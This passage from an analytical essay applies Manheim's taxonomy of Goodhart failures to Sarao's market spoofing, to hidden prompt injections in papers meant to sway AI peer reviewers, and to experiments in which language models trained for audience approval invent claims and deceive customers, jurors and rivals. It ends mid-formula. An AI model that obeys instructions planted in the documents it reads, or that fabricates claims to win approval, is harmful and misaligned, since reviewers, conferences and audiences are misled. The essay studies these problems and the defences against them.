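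Sarao was originally charged with 22 counts and pleaded guilty in November 2016 to two, one of wire fraud and one of spoofing. The spoofing count concerned one morning in March 2014, when he posted five orders for 300 contracts each and cancelled them all about an hour and a half later. The two counts carried a maximum of 30 years in prison. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, on top of the four months he had already spent in a London jail. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), prosecutors had asked for no more prison time, and the judge cited his "extraordinary cooperation" in identifying other market cheats.

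In the civil case brought by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, the court ordered him to give up $12.9 million in gains and pay a $25.7 million penalty. It also permanently banned him from trading. The National's *British flash crash trader sentenced to home incarceration for one year* reported that he had lost most of his earnings to fraudsters and that the US government had been unable to retrieve the money.

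### Did the orders help cause the flash crash?

At about 2:41 p.m. on 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index began its steepest fall of the day, which no news explained. It lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered almost all of them in the next fifteen.

The CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US share trading, first attributed the crash to a nervous market and one very large sale, an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts that the fund company Waddell & Reed started at 2:32 p.m. In 2015 the CFTC and the Justice Department named Sarao as another cause. According to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*, the CFTC's expert, the Berkeley professor Terrence Hendershott, concluded that the layering program had contributed to the imbalance that preceded the loss of liquidity. Sarao later admitted contributing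 to "an extreme order book imbalance", but the consent order contains no finding that he caused the crash.

Aldrich and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. Using data from 34 trading days, they related each five-second price change to the imbalance between buy and sell orders just before it. They estimate that sell orders for 2,400 extra contracts, at the depth where Sarao usually placed his, lower the price by at most 0.0135 basis points over the next five seconds (a basis point is a hundredth of a per cent). The largest effect in a second model, which covers about two minutes, is about 0.02 basis points. The market fell by about 500 basis points. They attribute the crash to Waddell & Reed's sale in an already unsettled market.

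Others objected on similar grounds. Lofchie's *Finance Professor Calls CFTC Allegations That Nav Sarao Caused Flash Crash "Outrageous"* reports that the finance professor Craig Pirrong argued that Hendershott's own estimates of the price effects were minuscule. IHS Markit's *A looter, yes. But the cause of the Flash Crash...Noooo* contrasts Sarao's orders, worth at most about $200 million, with the $4.1 billion sale. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) found that high-frequency traders as a group did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants.

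The size of the imbalance also suggests that Sarao's layered orders played a limited role. When he switched off the layering program at 2:40 p.m., its 3,600 contracts nearly equalled the whole buy side. If they were still 20 to 29 per cent of the sell side, there were between 3.4 and 5 contracts for sale for every contract bid for. Without them, there would still have been between 2.4 and 4. This calculation leaves out his manual orders, some of which stayed until 2:45. The timing is hard to interpret because the layered orders were gone when the steepest fall began, but some buyers may already have left after more than two hours of them.

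The regression estimates have a weakness too, because they average over mostly calmer days, and a market that buyers are abandoning may react very differently to the same orders. Aldrich and colleagues concede that nobody could now disprove that programs were looking for signals deep in the order book and that other traders left because of them.

A fraud can be profitable even if it has only a tiny effect on prices. On 4 May 2010 Sarao traded 130,030 contracts and made $876,823, or about $6.74 per contract. One tick is worth $12.50, so his profit averaged about half a tick per contract. The price fell by more than a tick on average while the layering program was running, but he chose when to run it, so his orders may not have caused the whole fall.

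The traders he deceived were victims of spoofing whether or not his orders helped cause the crash. If the orders did help cause it, the crash would be closer to accidental steering than to spoofing, because he wanted small, brief price changes, and Aldrich and colleagues argue that neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen a collapse.

### Manheim's three models

In Manheim's basic model of spoofing, the victim uses public data about the current state of the world to learn which actions will be rewarded. The opponent creates some of the events in that data, so the victim draws the wrong conclusion.

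Sarao's case is a slightly loose fit for this. His orders could deceive a program that had already learned, correctly, that heavy selling interest tends to precede a fall, because its latest reading of that interest would be false. If the program kept learning from the order book, the false orders would also weaken the relation it was trying to learn, as in the example where 75 per cent became 57.

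In the second model, active spoofing, the victim chooses which data to collect, and the opponent lures it to a source that seems especially informative. Manheim mentions honeypots, decoys that attract attention, and Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. For instance, a wind-turbine firm might send its measuring mast wherever early readings were most promising. A landowner who faked the early readings on one plot could then influence both where the firm measured and what it found.

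Traders can also defend against false orders by choosing their own data. In 2009 Sarao asked for software that would withdraw the rest of an order as soon as a small part of it traded. If somebody bought two contracts from his 500-contract order, the software would withdraw the other 498. A suspicious trader could therefore have exposed such an order by buying two contracts, but only if it was at the best price. The layered orders were several ticks away, so nobody could test them without first buying everything in front of them.

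In the third model, filtering, the opponent hides true evidence instead of adding false evidence. Manheim's example is a trader who uses private transactions or a dark pool, a trading venue that doesn't display its orders. Suppose investors want to sell 10,000 shares and buy 10,000. If 6,000 of the shares for sale go to a dark pool, the public book shows 4,000 for sale against 10,000 bids, a ratio of 0.4. A spoofer would have to add 15,000 false bids to produce the same ratio. Every order left in the public book is genuine, so checking each one would not reveal that others are missing.

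This kind of filtering is legal, and a trader with a large holding may only want to avoid moving the price. It may also be temporary, because US firms report off-exchange share trades to an industry regulator and the reports go into a public data feed. Reporting can also fail without an opponent interfering. Aldrich and colleagues found that some reports of trades in a large index fund arrived increasingly late during the flash crash, so traders received stale prices. The delay began at about the same time as the crash, and the recovery started soon after the late reports began to carry a label. The researchers call any causal link preliminary and tenuous.

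### Is a cancelled order false evidence?

The journal reviewer thought that spoofed orders belonged under adversarial misalignment. This was reasonable, since in both cases an opponent exploits what the victim infers from the market, and the paper uses the term "momentum ignition" for its example of each. Manheim replied that only the cancelled order is false evidence.

In his example, a share trades at $5. A program posts an order to buy a million shares at $10 and cancels it at once. Another program buys shares to fill the order, perhaps from the first program, but the order is gone. The second program's inference from the order was correct, because buying at any price below $10 would have made money if the order had been real.

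This gives a usable rule, which is to ask whether the victim would have lost if the evidence had been true. A fake hotel review is clearly spoofing by this rule, because the stay it describes never happened. Sarao's orders are harder to classify, because they did exist. Anyone could trade with one before he cancelled it, and in 2009 he complained to a programmer that he was "getting hit on my spoofs all the time". Other traders faced the same risk. In gold futures, the consultancy CRA (2022) found that 17 per cent of trades occurred when at least two prices traded within the same millisecond, so even an order one step behind the best price may trade in full.

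Sarao's orders were really in the book, but they gave other traders the false impression that he wanted to sell. A genuine trade can deceive in the same way. If someone buys shares only to start a rush, the purchase is real, but it misleads others into thinking the buyer believes in the company. If the buyer did believe in it, the people who followed might not have lost money. Manheim's rule therefore separates the two cases only if an order must reflect the trader's intentions to count as "true", while a trade only has to have happened.

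The two modes are better distinguished by their cost to the manipulator. An order is evidence of supply because its owner risks having to honour it. Sarao's programs removed nearly all of that risk, and fewer than one in 200 of his layered orders traded even in part. Someone who makes a genuine purchase to mislead others has to pay for it and may be left with the shares. The distinction is useful in practice because an exchange could deter spoofing by making orders harder or more expensive to cancel. But the boundary is gradual. Sarao's 2,000-contract orders at the best price were closer to genuine offers than his layered orders, though they too rarely traded.

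The reviewer also asked whether changing the distribution of the data wasn't the same as generating new data. Manheim answered that an opponent may be able to hide true data when fabricating data is impossible or too expensive, or to fabricate data when hiding it is. Spoofing and filtering therefore differ in what the opponent can do, though their effect on the victim can be identical, as the ratio of 0.4 shows.

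Manheim distinguishes spoofing from intercepting data, a form of goal co-option, by where the tampering happens, and the distinction works well here. Sarao posted his orders in the public book, so every trader saw the same false total, and comparing copies of the book would not have exposed him. An opponent who altered one firm's copy would deceive only that firm, which could discover the tampering by comparing its copy with another. The distinction is less clear when planted data can take control of the system that reads it, as with hidden instructions to AI systems.

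### Could other traders have corrected for it?

If a program sold because of the layered orders, it did so while Sarao was running software that kept those orders from being filled until he cancelled them. The sale is still a mistake if he keeps doing exactly that, so the case passes the hold-fixed test. It can be described with one optimizer, the program, which relies on an instrument that gives false readings, like the wind gauge with a motor on its cups. This is metric manipulation, a form of causal Goodhart.

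As with the two booksellers, it matters whether we hold fixed a rule or its latest output. If the orders had stayed in place until someone filled them, they would have been real supply, and the inference from them would have been sound. But Sarao already intended to cancel the orders when he posted them, so it is more natural to hold his plan fixed than his orders.

The comparison with a faulty instrument works for one bad trade but not for a long series of them, because a motor on a wind gauge does not change speed when the firm begins to correct for it. In February 2009, Sarao asked a programmer to make his order sizes easy to vary, since traders who kept noticing the same sizes would realize what he was doing, "rendering my spoofing pointless". If they had learned to ignore one pattern, he would probably have switched to another, and an analysis that holds his conduct fixed leaves out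 this adaptation.

His remark is also good evidence that the case passes the full-knowledge test. A trader who correctly predicts that an order will disappear can leave it out of the count. The trader might still sell, expecting others to be fooled, but would then be profiting from the deception. Filtering also passes, because a trader who knows about the hidden shares can add them back.

Knowing that spoofing is common is much less useful, because the order book shows only totals and traders can't tell which orders are false. Years after Sarao's plea, the CFTC found that another trader had spoofed in the same E-mini market between May and December 2022, according to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Sanctions Colorado Trader And Illinois Company To Pay $200,000 For Spoofing* (2025).

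## Goal co-option: hidden instructions to AI reviewers

In goal co-option, which Manheim also calls direct hacking, the opponent controls the system that the victim runs on or relies on. Sarao, by contrast, could add orders to a book that every trader saw, but he had no access to the software that other traders ran. Manheim expects opponents to be tempted to attack insecure computers because breaking into one may take much less effort than fooling the program that runs on it.

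### Three forms of tampering

Manheim describes three forms of goal co-option. A landowner who obtained a password to the wind-turbine firm's computers could use any of them. He could change the firm's reward function by rewriting the formula that ranks sites so that his swampy plots come out on top. He could intercept the output by altering the list of chosen sites on its way to the purchasing department. Or he could alter the stored data, either the wind readings or the labels (the records of which past sites turned out well).

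An intruder might also watch without changing anything. Manheim doesn't count this as an attack, but a landowner who had read the formula would know which plots to submit.

Manheim's example of altered labels comes from an earlier period of machine learning. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert studied support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples by placing a boundary as far as possible from the nearest example on either side. According to Manheim, changing a limited number of training labels could make such a machine perform much worse.

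Suppose a mail filter learns from eight messages by counting the suspicious words in each. The four legitimate messages contain 0, 1, 2 and 3 such words, and the four spam messages contain 7, 8, 9 and 10. The simplest support vector machine puts the boundary halfway between 3 and 7, at 5. An intruder then relabels the message with 7 suspicious words as legitimate. The boundary moves to 7.5, halfway between 7 and 8, and the filter now lets through new messages with 6 or 7 suspicious words. Changing one label has this much effect because only the examples nearest the boundary determine its position.

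The messages are the same as before. An opponent without access to the labels would have to send mail and hope the filter's owner misjudged it.

### Papers with concealed text

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had put hidden instructions in papers on arXiv, a server where authors post papers before peer review. The instructions told language models to review the paper favourably. The text was white on a white background or extremely small, so people could not see it, but a model would read it with the rest of the file. The authors were evidently counting on some reviewers to give the paper to a chatbot instead of reading it. This technique is a form of *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in material that a language model will process.

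*AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Nikkei counted 17 papers from 14 institutions in eight countries, most of them in computer science. Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* reports that Nature separately found 18, whose authors listed 44 institutions in 11 countries. The two sets probably overlap.

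*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) also found 18 manuscripts with hidden prompts and sorted the prompts by content. Ten demanded a positive review, three told the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three supplied an outline of the whole review, including which minor weaknesses to mention. Much of the wording was nearly identical across papers, so Lin suspects that authors copied it from one another. Smithsonian Magazine identifies a November 2024 social media post by an Nvidia researcher as a possible origin.

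Lin found no cases on four other preprint servers or in published journals, but treats 18 as a minimum because authors can add hidden instructions for the review and delete them before posting the paper. Consistent with this, Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, later found a hidden instruction inside a figure in a preprint but not in the journal version. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis retracted a paper published in a biomechanics journal after its authors confirmed that they had inserted instructions for an AI reviewer.

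All these counts are of attempts. They don't show that a hidden instruction ever got a paper accepted.

Some authors called the practice inappropriate, and one planned to withdraw the paper. Others defended it as a trap for lazy reviewers. In APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), an author compares it to putting hot sauce in one's lunch to catch a colleague who steals it, which harms nobody who follows the rules. Lin objects that a real trap would use an instruction that didn't benefit the author. This is convincing, because an author who receives undeserved praise has little reason to report the reviewer. Still, Collu, Confalonieri and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of authors who might hide instructions, not all of them malicious. The motive doesn't affect the classification, since Manheim's definition of a multi-agent failure doesn't require malice.

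### How much the instructions change a review

Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, had a range of language models write 1,000 reviews of papers submitted to a major machine-learning conference. With simple hidden instructions, acceptance rates reached 100 per cent in some cases. However, many models recommended acceptance more than 95 per cent of the time without any hidden text. For those models, the instruction could add at most 5 percentage points, and even without it their recommendations did little to distinguish good papers from bad ones.

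Hidden instructions may have more effect on scores. Lin cites an experiment in which hidden text raised the average score from 5.34 to 7.99. In *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025) inserted equivalent instructions in four languages into about 500 accepted papers and also found substantial changes in scores.

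In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review*, Torrielli describes uploading papers with hidden instructions to the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, as a reviewer would. ChatGPT followed the instructions 78 per cent of the time and Gemini 86 per cent. Some instructions were to praise the paper and others were to write no review at all, so these percentages measure how often the chatbots complied, not how much scores changed.

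The effect on a real decision also depends on how many reviewers use AI. According to Torrielli, AI wrote or helped to write 15 to 21 per cent of reviews at major AI conferences. If a paper has three reviewers who decide independently, the probability that at least one uses AI is between 1 − 0.85³ and 1 − 0.79³, or 39 to 51 per cent. If one of the three scores then rises by 2.65 points, as in the experiment Lin cites, the average rises by about 0.9. This estimate is probably too high for most papers, because many reviewers who use AI only polish their own text with it and never upload the paper.

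The instructions don't always work. In Lin's test, they had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for negative or critical comments.

### Conference rules in 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned its 2025 reviewers from writing reviews with language models, but it did not accept the ban as an excuse for authors who hid instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, ICML compared these authors to someone who bribes a reviewer, which is misconduct even though reviewers aren't supposed to take bribes.

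For 2026, ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids all prompt injection intended to manipulate language models. If a paper breaks this rule, the conference may reject every submission by any of its authors, including authors who didn't know about the hidden text. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that this gives heads of research groups a reason to check what their co-authors submit. In February 2026, ICML added that it would not penalize text meant only to detect AI use by reviewers.

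The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) reaches a similar result on different grounds. Its 2026 policy treats a hidden request that produces a favourable AI review as collusion, as if the author had asked the reviewer directly, and holds both the author and the reviewer responsible. Inserting the text counts as attempted collusion even if it doesn't produce a favourable review.

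Conference organizers have also used hidden instructions. ICML assigned some reviewers, with their agreement, to a policy that banned language models entirely. It then hid an instruction in every submitted paper telling language models to include two particular phrases in their reviews. Software drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the probability of any given pair was less than one in ten billion. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that the method caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. ICML rejected 497 papers as a result, about 2 per cent of all submissions.

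NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, did something similar later in 2026. The confidentiality rule in its handbook forbids reviewers to share submissions with language models that the conference has not approved (NeurIPS, 2026). The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) reports that one reviewer, Sören Auer, initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text.

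### When the evidence contains the task

A researcher who submits a paper controls only that document. If the victim is the language model, this rules out goal co-option under Manheim's 2019 definition, because the researcher has no access to the model's computer, reward function or stored data. That leaves input spoofing, which means planting false evidence.

This doesn't fit well either. False evidence about a paper would be something like an invented experiment. An instruction to praise the paper is neither true nor false, and a model can obey it without forming a mistaken belief about the paper's quality.

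The difficulty comes from how language models receive their work. An ordinary scoring program computes

s = f(x),

where x is the paper and the programmer has fixed the rule f in advance. An author can change x, and thereby the score, but not the rule. A language model computes something more like

s = g(t, x),

where t is the task. The model has to work out t from a text that also includes x. Developers mark where the user's request begins and ends, and train models to give it priority, but this is a learned tendency and not a barrier. A sentence inside the paper can therefore change t. Techdirt quotes a Louisiana judge, Scott Schlegel, who raised the same concern about courts: a program that summarizes a brief might not separate the court's own directions from directions that one party has hidden in the filing.

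Suppose an AI reviewer would normally give a weak paper 3 and a good one 6. If each author adds an invented experiment that raises the score by 2 points, the papers get 5 and 8. The reviewer is still assessing them, and the better paper still scores higher. If each author instead gets the reviewer to write praise without assessing the paper, both might score 8. A rise in the average score from 5.34 to 7.99 could have either cause.

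Instructions that have nothing to do with merit are better evidence of goal co-option. No claim about a paper, true or false, would give a chatbot a reason to refuse to review it or to include two phrases from a random list. Yet the chatbots Torrielli tested usually followed such instructions, and Agarwal and colleagues found that most leading models followed theirs more than 80 per cent of the time in tests shortly before the January 2026 deadline. In these cases the document changed the chatbot's task. Lin's failed attempts show that the user's own request can outweigh the document's influence.

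The classification also depends on who counts as the victim. The same hidden sentence can be spoofing if the victim is the language model and co-option if the victim is the conference, or the reviewer who pastes in the chatbot's text. In the second case, an author who can direct the model has some control over a system the victim relies on, which comes close to Manheim's definition of goal co-option. It would then most resemble output interception, because the review that reaches the conference is no longer the one the conference asked for.

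The organizers' traps fit the 2019 definition better than the authors' hidden text does. ICML and NeurIPS control the files that reviewers download, and they altered them to change what the reviewers' software would write, which is data interception by a party with real access. Sara Atito, a NeurIPS reviewer, found the planted text in the organizers' version of her own paper. Comparing two copies that should match is how one would expect to expose interception.

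### Does the line between the two modes survive?

Manheim told the journal reviewer that spoofing and data interception differ in where the tampering happens. For a language model, location no longer distinguishes false evidence from a changed task, because both can arrive in the same document. The best argument for keeping the modes separate, rather than merging them, is that they call for different remedies.

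For comparison, *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) describes an experiment in which software reworded papers' abstracts to get higher ratings from AI reviewers, without adding any instruction or changing the scientific content. Ratings rose by 1.31 points out of 10 with one model as the reviewer and by 0.88 with another. The strongest version succeeded about 38 per cent of the time, and more than half the time when the original review had recommended rejection. It took about five minutes and cost about one dollar per paper.

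Lin suggests that journals compare the text a program extracts from a file with the text visible on the page. A mismatch would reveal hidden instructions, but this check would not catch a reworded abstract, which is in plain sight and, as Gal points out, hard to tell from ordinary editing. Countering rewording requires a reviewer with better scientific judgement, who gives less weight to how an abstract sounds. But better judgement would not protect a model that stops using it when it follows instructions in a document. That model needs a way to keep the contents of a paper from changing its task.

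Limiting what the AI review can decide helps in both cases. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which runs another large conference, has added an AI review to every paper since its 2026 meeting. Lin notes that these reviews contain no scores and that humans make the final decisions.

The distinction is therefore worth keeping for language models, but it should depend on whether the opponent changes the evidence or the task, not on whether the opponent has access to the machine. This is closer to Manheim's original forum post, which considered the effect on the victim's goal. The drawback is that access is easier to establish. Nobody knows exactly why the reworded abstracts worked, and some of the phrases may have acted on the models as faint instructions. A visible sentence that calls the results groundbreaking is a claim to a human reader, but to a language model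 it could be partly a cue about what sort of review to write.

### Fixed papers and forewarned reviewers

A paper's hidden text doesn't change after submission. If we hold the author's conduct fixed from then on, a conference that relies on the AI review still gets a misleading score. The case therefore passes the hold-fixed test, and it can be described with a single optimizer, the conference, using a measure that the paper being scored can alter. As with the leaderboard, the answer changes if we hold conduct fixed from an earlier point. Before reviewers began using AI, authors had no reason to hide instructions for it, and if they had kept submitting ordinary papers, this failure would not have occurred.

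The full-knowledge test is easy to apply to a human reviewer. Someone who correctly predicts that a paper contains a hidden instruction can delete it, ignore the chatbot's verdict or read the paper themselves. General publicity protects reviewers much less than a correct prediction does. The ICML trap was public knowledge for almost the whole review period and easy to avoid, but hundreds of reviewers still fell into it, either because they hadn't heard of it or because they didn't bother to check.

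The test is harder to apply to the language model itself. The test adds knowledge and keeps everything else the same, including the failing party's goal. But a warning to the model is just more text in the same input, where it competes with the hidden instruction. If the model follows the warning, it keeps its original task and the case passes. If it follows the hidden instruction, it succeeds at the new task, and the outcome is a failure only for the person who set the original task.

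### Metric failure or security breach

Rewriting a program's reward function looks more like a security breach than an example of Goodhart's law. Manheim excludes failures that don't directly involve over-optimizing a metric, so goal co-option may not belong on his list.

One way to decide is to imagine that the victim's metric is perfect, so that M always equals G. Regressional and extremal failures then disappear, because optimizing M also optimizes G. But an intruder can still rewrite the reward function to make the program pursue something else, or alter a conference's list of accepted papers even if the conference chose them by lottery. Both failures are security breaches that an imperfect metric doesn't explain. The usual defences, such as passwords, access logs and backup copies, would work just as well for a system that optimized nothing.

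Altered labels are a mixed case. The intruder needs access, but the program then causes the harm by optimizing for a corrupted standard. The amount of harm depends on how sensitive the program's method is to a few wrong examples.

Hidden instructions are more clearly a metric failure. The AI reviewer's score stands in for the paper's quality, and an author raises the score without improving the paper. The author would gain nothing if the score tracked quality under all conditions, including when hidden text is present. Like Sarao's false orders, this is metric manipulation. It is also a security breach, because the author gets a program to follow instructions that the author has no right to give.

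## Rivals for one audience: a training experiment with language models

An author who hides instructions in a paper is trying to fool a reviewer, but companies that write advertisements with language models may only be trying to outsell each other, without touching one another's software or data. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, argue that such competition can still make the models deceptive. They trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, and found that the messages became more popular and, in most cases, less honest. A failure in which several optimizers pursue the same metric, here audience approval, has no obvious place on Manheim's list, but it is less clear that the experiment contains several optimizers.

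### How the training worked

El and Zou used two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the sales task, a model wrote a one-paragraph pitch for an electronics product from its Amazon description. In the other two tasks, it wrote a campaign speech from a candidate's biography or a social media post from a news article. El and Zou instructed the models to write persuasively but stay true to the source.

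OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played the audience in 20 roles, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each audience member read two messages, wrote down some thoughts and chose one of the two messages. The audience saw only the messages, so it couldn't check a pitch against the product description.

In the first training method, *rejection fine-tuning*, the model wrote two messages about the same source and then learned to imitate the one that most of the audience preferred. The second method, *text feedback*, also trained the model to predict what the 20 audience members had thought of the two messages. Each task had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

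To measure popularity, El and Zou had the audience choose between messages from the trained model and the untrained one. To detect deception, they asked GPT-4o one question about each message. For sales pitches, they asked whether the message involved conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive in commerce. For speeches and posts, they asked about "disinformation", which meant any number or quantitative claim not in the source, so an invented quotation without a number would not count. They also asked separately whether messages used populist phrases such as "take back" and whether they encouraged unsafe or illegal acts. El and Zou labelled 100 messages by hand and mostly agreed with GPT-4o, but agreed least often about whether a message encouraged unsafe acts.

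### Popularity and deception

In the table, RFT is rejection fine-tuning and TFB is text feedback. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean that training made no difference. The last three columns give the share of messages with misrepresentation (sales) or invented numbers (elections and social media).

| Task and model | Win rate, RFT | Win rate, TFB | Deceptive before | After RFT | After TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
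| Sales, Qwen | 50.1% | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4% | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4% | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

Populist language also rose, from 26.7 to about 30 per cent of Qwen's speeches and from 23.0 to at most 25.0 per cent of Llama's. Unsafe encouragement stayed below 2 per cent of posts.

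The paper's abstract misleadingly pairs some of these figures, which come from different models or training methods. The 6.3 per cent increase in sales comes from Llama trained with rejection fine-tuning, while the 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama trained with text feedback. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. Only the social media figures, a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement and 188.6 per cent more disinformation, come from one model trained in one way.

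Large relative increases can also come from very few messages. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57 per cent under rejection fine-tuning, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. If each pitch is an independent draw, the standard error of that difference is about 5, so chance could easily explain it. El and Zou report standard deviations, but they calculated these by running the GPT-4o check three times, so they measure the detector's consistency rather than how much the result would vary between training runs. The increase in Qwen's posts with invented numbers, from about 17 to 49, is much stronger evidence.

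El and Zou rely on the overall pattern, an increase in nine of ten combinations of model and measure. But popularity and deception did not always rise together. Qwen's pitches became more deceptive without attracting noticeably more customers, while Llama's posts got more likes and contained fewer invented numbers.

The pattern also depends on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether each person lived in a city. The gains in popularity remained, but the average changes in content were quite different.

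| Measure | Audience with biographies | Audience with demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | +29% | +18% |
| Populism in elections | +10% | +19% |
| Invented numbers in elections | +25% | 0% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | +22% | −6% |
| Invented numbers on social media | +71% | +9% |

The last figure combines a 77 per cent rise for one version of Qwen with declines for the other three trained models. El and Zou accept that the strength of the effect varies with the audience and the measure.

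In a test of sales pitches on real people, 38 participants made 925 choices and preferred the trained model's pitch 56.2 per cent of the time, close to the 55.9 per cent in simulation. This is good evidence that the training made pitches more appealing to people, but it doesn't show that deception made them appealing. The participants couldn't check the claims either.

### Who is the victim?

In one example, the trained model praises the "soft and flexible silicone material" of a watch case, although the product description never mentions silicone. For the customer, this is input spoofing, because the model invented the evidence and a customer who wanted silicone would have lost nothing if the claim had been true. It could also count as adversarial misalignment, because the training favoured messages that appeal to customers who know little about the product. A populist speech fits only adversarial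 misalignment, because a slogan like "fight for the people" isn't false evidence of anything specific.

Both classifications treat the audience as the victim and the seller as the opponent, and leave out the rivalry between sellers. The modes fit that rivalry badly, because no seller feeds a rival false data, exploits gaps in the rival's model or controls the rival's computers. Training on approval weakened the effect of the instruction to stay truthful, which resembles goal co-option, but the developers did this to their own model.

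Coordination failure is a closer match. If every seller exaggerates, they may all end up with the same sales as before, like the laboratories that spend more and more on applications for the same grants. But that would require the sellers to respond to each other. Accidental steering would require harm that no seller could cause alone, whereas a single seller can deceive a customer about silicone. It would apply, for example, if so many pitches were false that customers stopped believing any of them.

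### The missing rival

El and Zou say that misalignment "consistently emerges from market competition", but the two messages the audience compares during training come from the same model. The developer generates two attempts, keeps the more popular one and trains the model to write more like it. This is a small version of the selection Gao and colleagues studied, which also involved only one developer.

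A second model appears only in the test after training, and it is the untrained version of the first. During training, the model therefore never learns from losing to a competitor or faces one that responds to its exaggerations. The "race to the bottom" that El and Zou warn about is a prediction that their experiment did not test.

An ordinary Goodhart failure with a single optimizer explains the results equally well. The audience likes specific details and can't check them, so training rewards a model that sometimes invents them. A monopolist who trained a model on customers' ratings would have the same problem. This is metric manipulation, because the model makes the product sound better without improving it.

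El and Zou also did not compare their models with a copy trained on messages picked at random. That comparison could have shown whether training a model on its own writing makes it less accurate even when the audience's preferences have no influence. It would be especially useful for Qwen's sales pitches, where misrepresentation rose but popularity hardly changed.

### Later experiments

A year later, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained a persuader that had no rival. The persuader, a Qwen3 model with 4 or 8 billion parameters, played the prosecutor in historical cases from London's Old Bailey court, and a larger Qwen model played the juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and was rewarded according to how far it raised the juror's stated probability of convicting over three rounds.

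When the juror started at 10 per cent, the prosecutor invented about one claim per case before training and more than six after 100 training steps. With the 4-billion-parameter model, 73 per cent of cases contained false information after training when the juror started at 50 per cent, and nearly all did when the juror was harder to convince. Pressure to persuade can therefore greatly increase deception even without a competitor.

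This is strong evidence that deception of this kind doesn't need a rival, but it doesn't show whether a rival would make it worse. Wei and colleagues used a different task and training method from El and Zou, and they didn't test a version with a defence lawyer. A defence lawyer might even have reduced the deception by pointing out which claims were invented.

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two AI bidders with private information about their own abilities competed for a client's contract. In one format, they could rewrite their strategies after seeing how a session had gone. When the rules allowed deception, Qwen3-Max's win rate rose from 12 to 56 per cent after it revised its strategy, and its bids contained more falsehoods.

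All three bidding formats have an opponent, but two of them allow a partial comparison. When bidders submitted a single proposal without seeing the other's, and the instructions didn't mention deception, 84 to 94 per cent of sessions contained a falsehood. When they could read and challenge each other's claims over several rounds, the range was 80 to 92 per cent. Contact with the rival made little difference, though these rates were already so high that they could hardly have risen. Bidders who saw nothing of their opponent still knew they had one, so the comparison can't show how they would behave without a rival.

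In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026), language models ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. Li and colleagues classified 12.6 per cent of 2,583 emails between competitors as misaligned, mostly because of false factual claims. For 12 of the models, they also compared average profit with competitors ($1,447) and without ($3,076), but the comparison covers business results, not honesty. The agents buy from suppliers in both settings, so counting their false claims to suppliers would come closer to testing whether competition affects honesty.

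Li and colleagues have evidence that agents react to each other. An agent that had recently received a misaligned email from a competitor had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. The odds were still 1.42 times as high when they compared each agent only with itself. They didn't randomly assign the emails, so this doesn't prove that receiving one caused an agent to send one, but an experiment with a frozen rival would miss any such reaction.

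### A control that could settle it

A researcher could train copies of one model on the same products and the same audience under three conditions:

- **No rival.** Each customer sees one pitch and says how likely they are to buy. The developer keeps the better-rated of two attempts.
- **Fixed rival.** Each pitch appears next to one from the untrained model, which never changes.
- **Responsive rival.** Two copies train separately for several rounds, and customers always compare their latest pitches.

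All three would need the same number of attempts and training steps. If deception rose equally in all of them, competition would add nothing. If it rose most with the responsive rival, that would support El and Zou's explanation. The researcher should also compare deception at equal levels of popularity, measured against the untrained model, because competition might only speed up the same process.

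Theory alone can't predict the outcome. Suppose a sale is worth 1 to a seller who exaggerates by an amount x, and the customer's alternative has an appeal of y. As in the leaderboard's formula, let the chance of a sale be

P = eˣ / (eˣ + eʸ),

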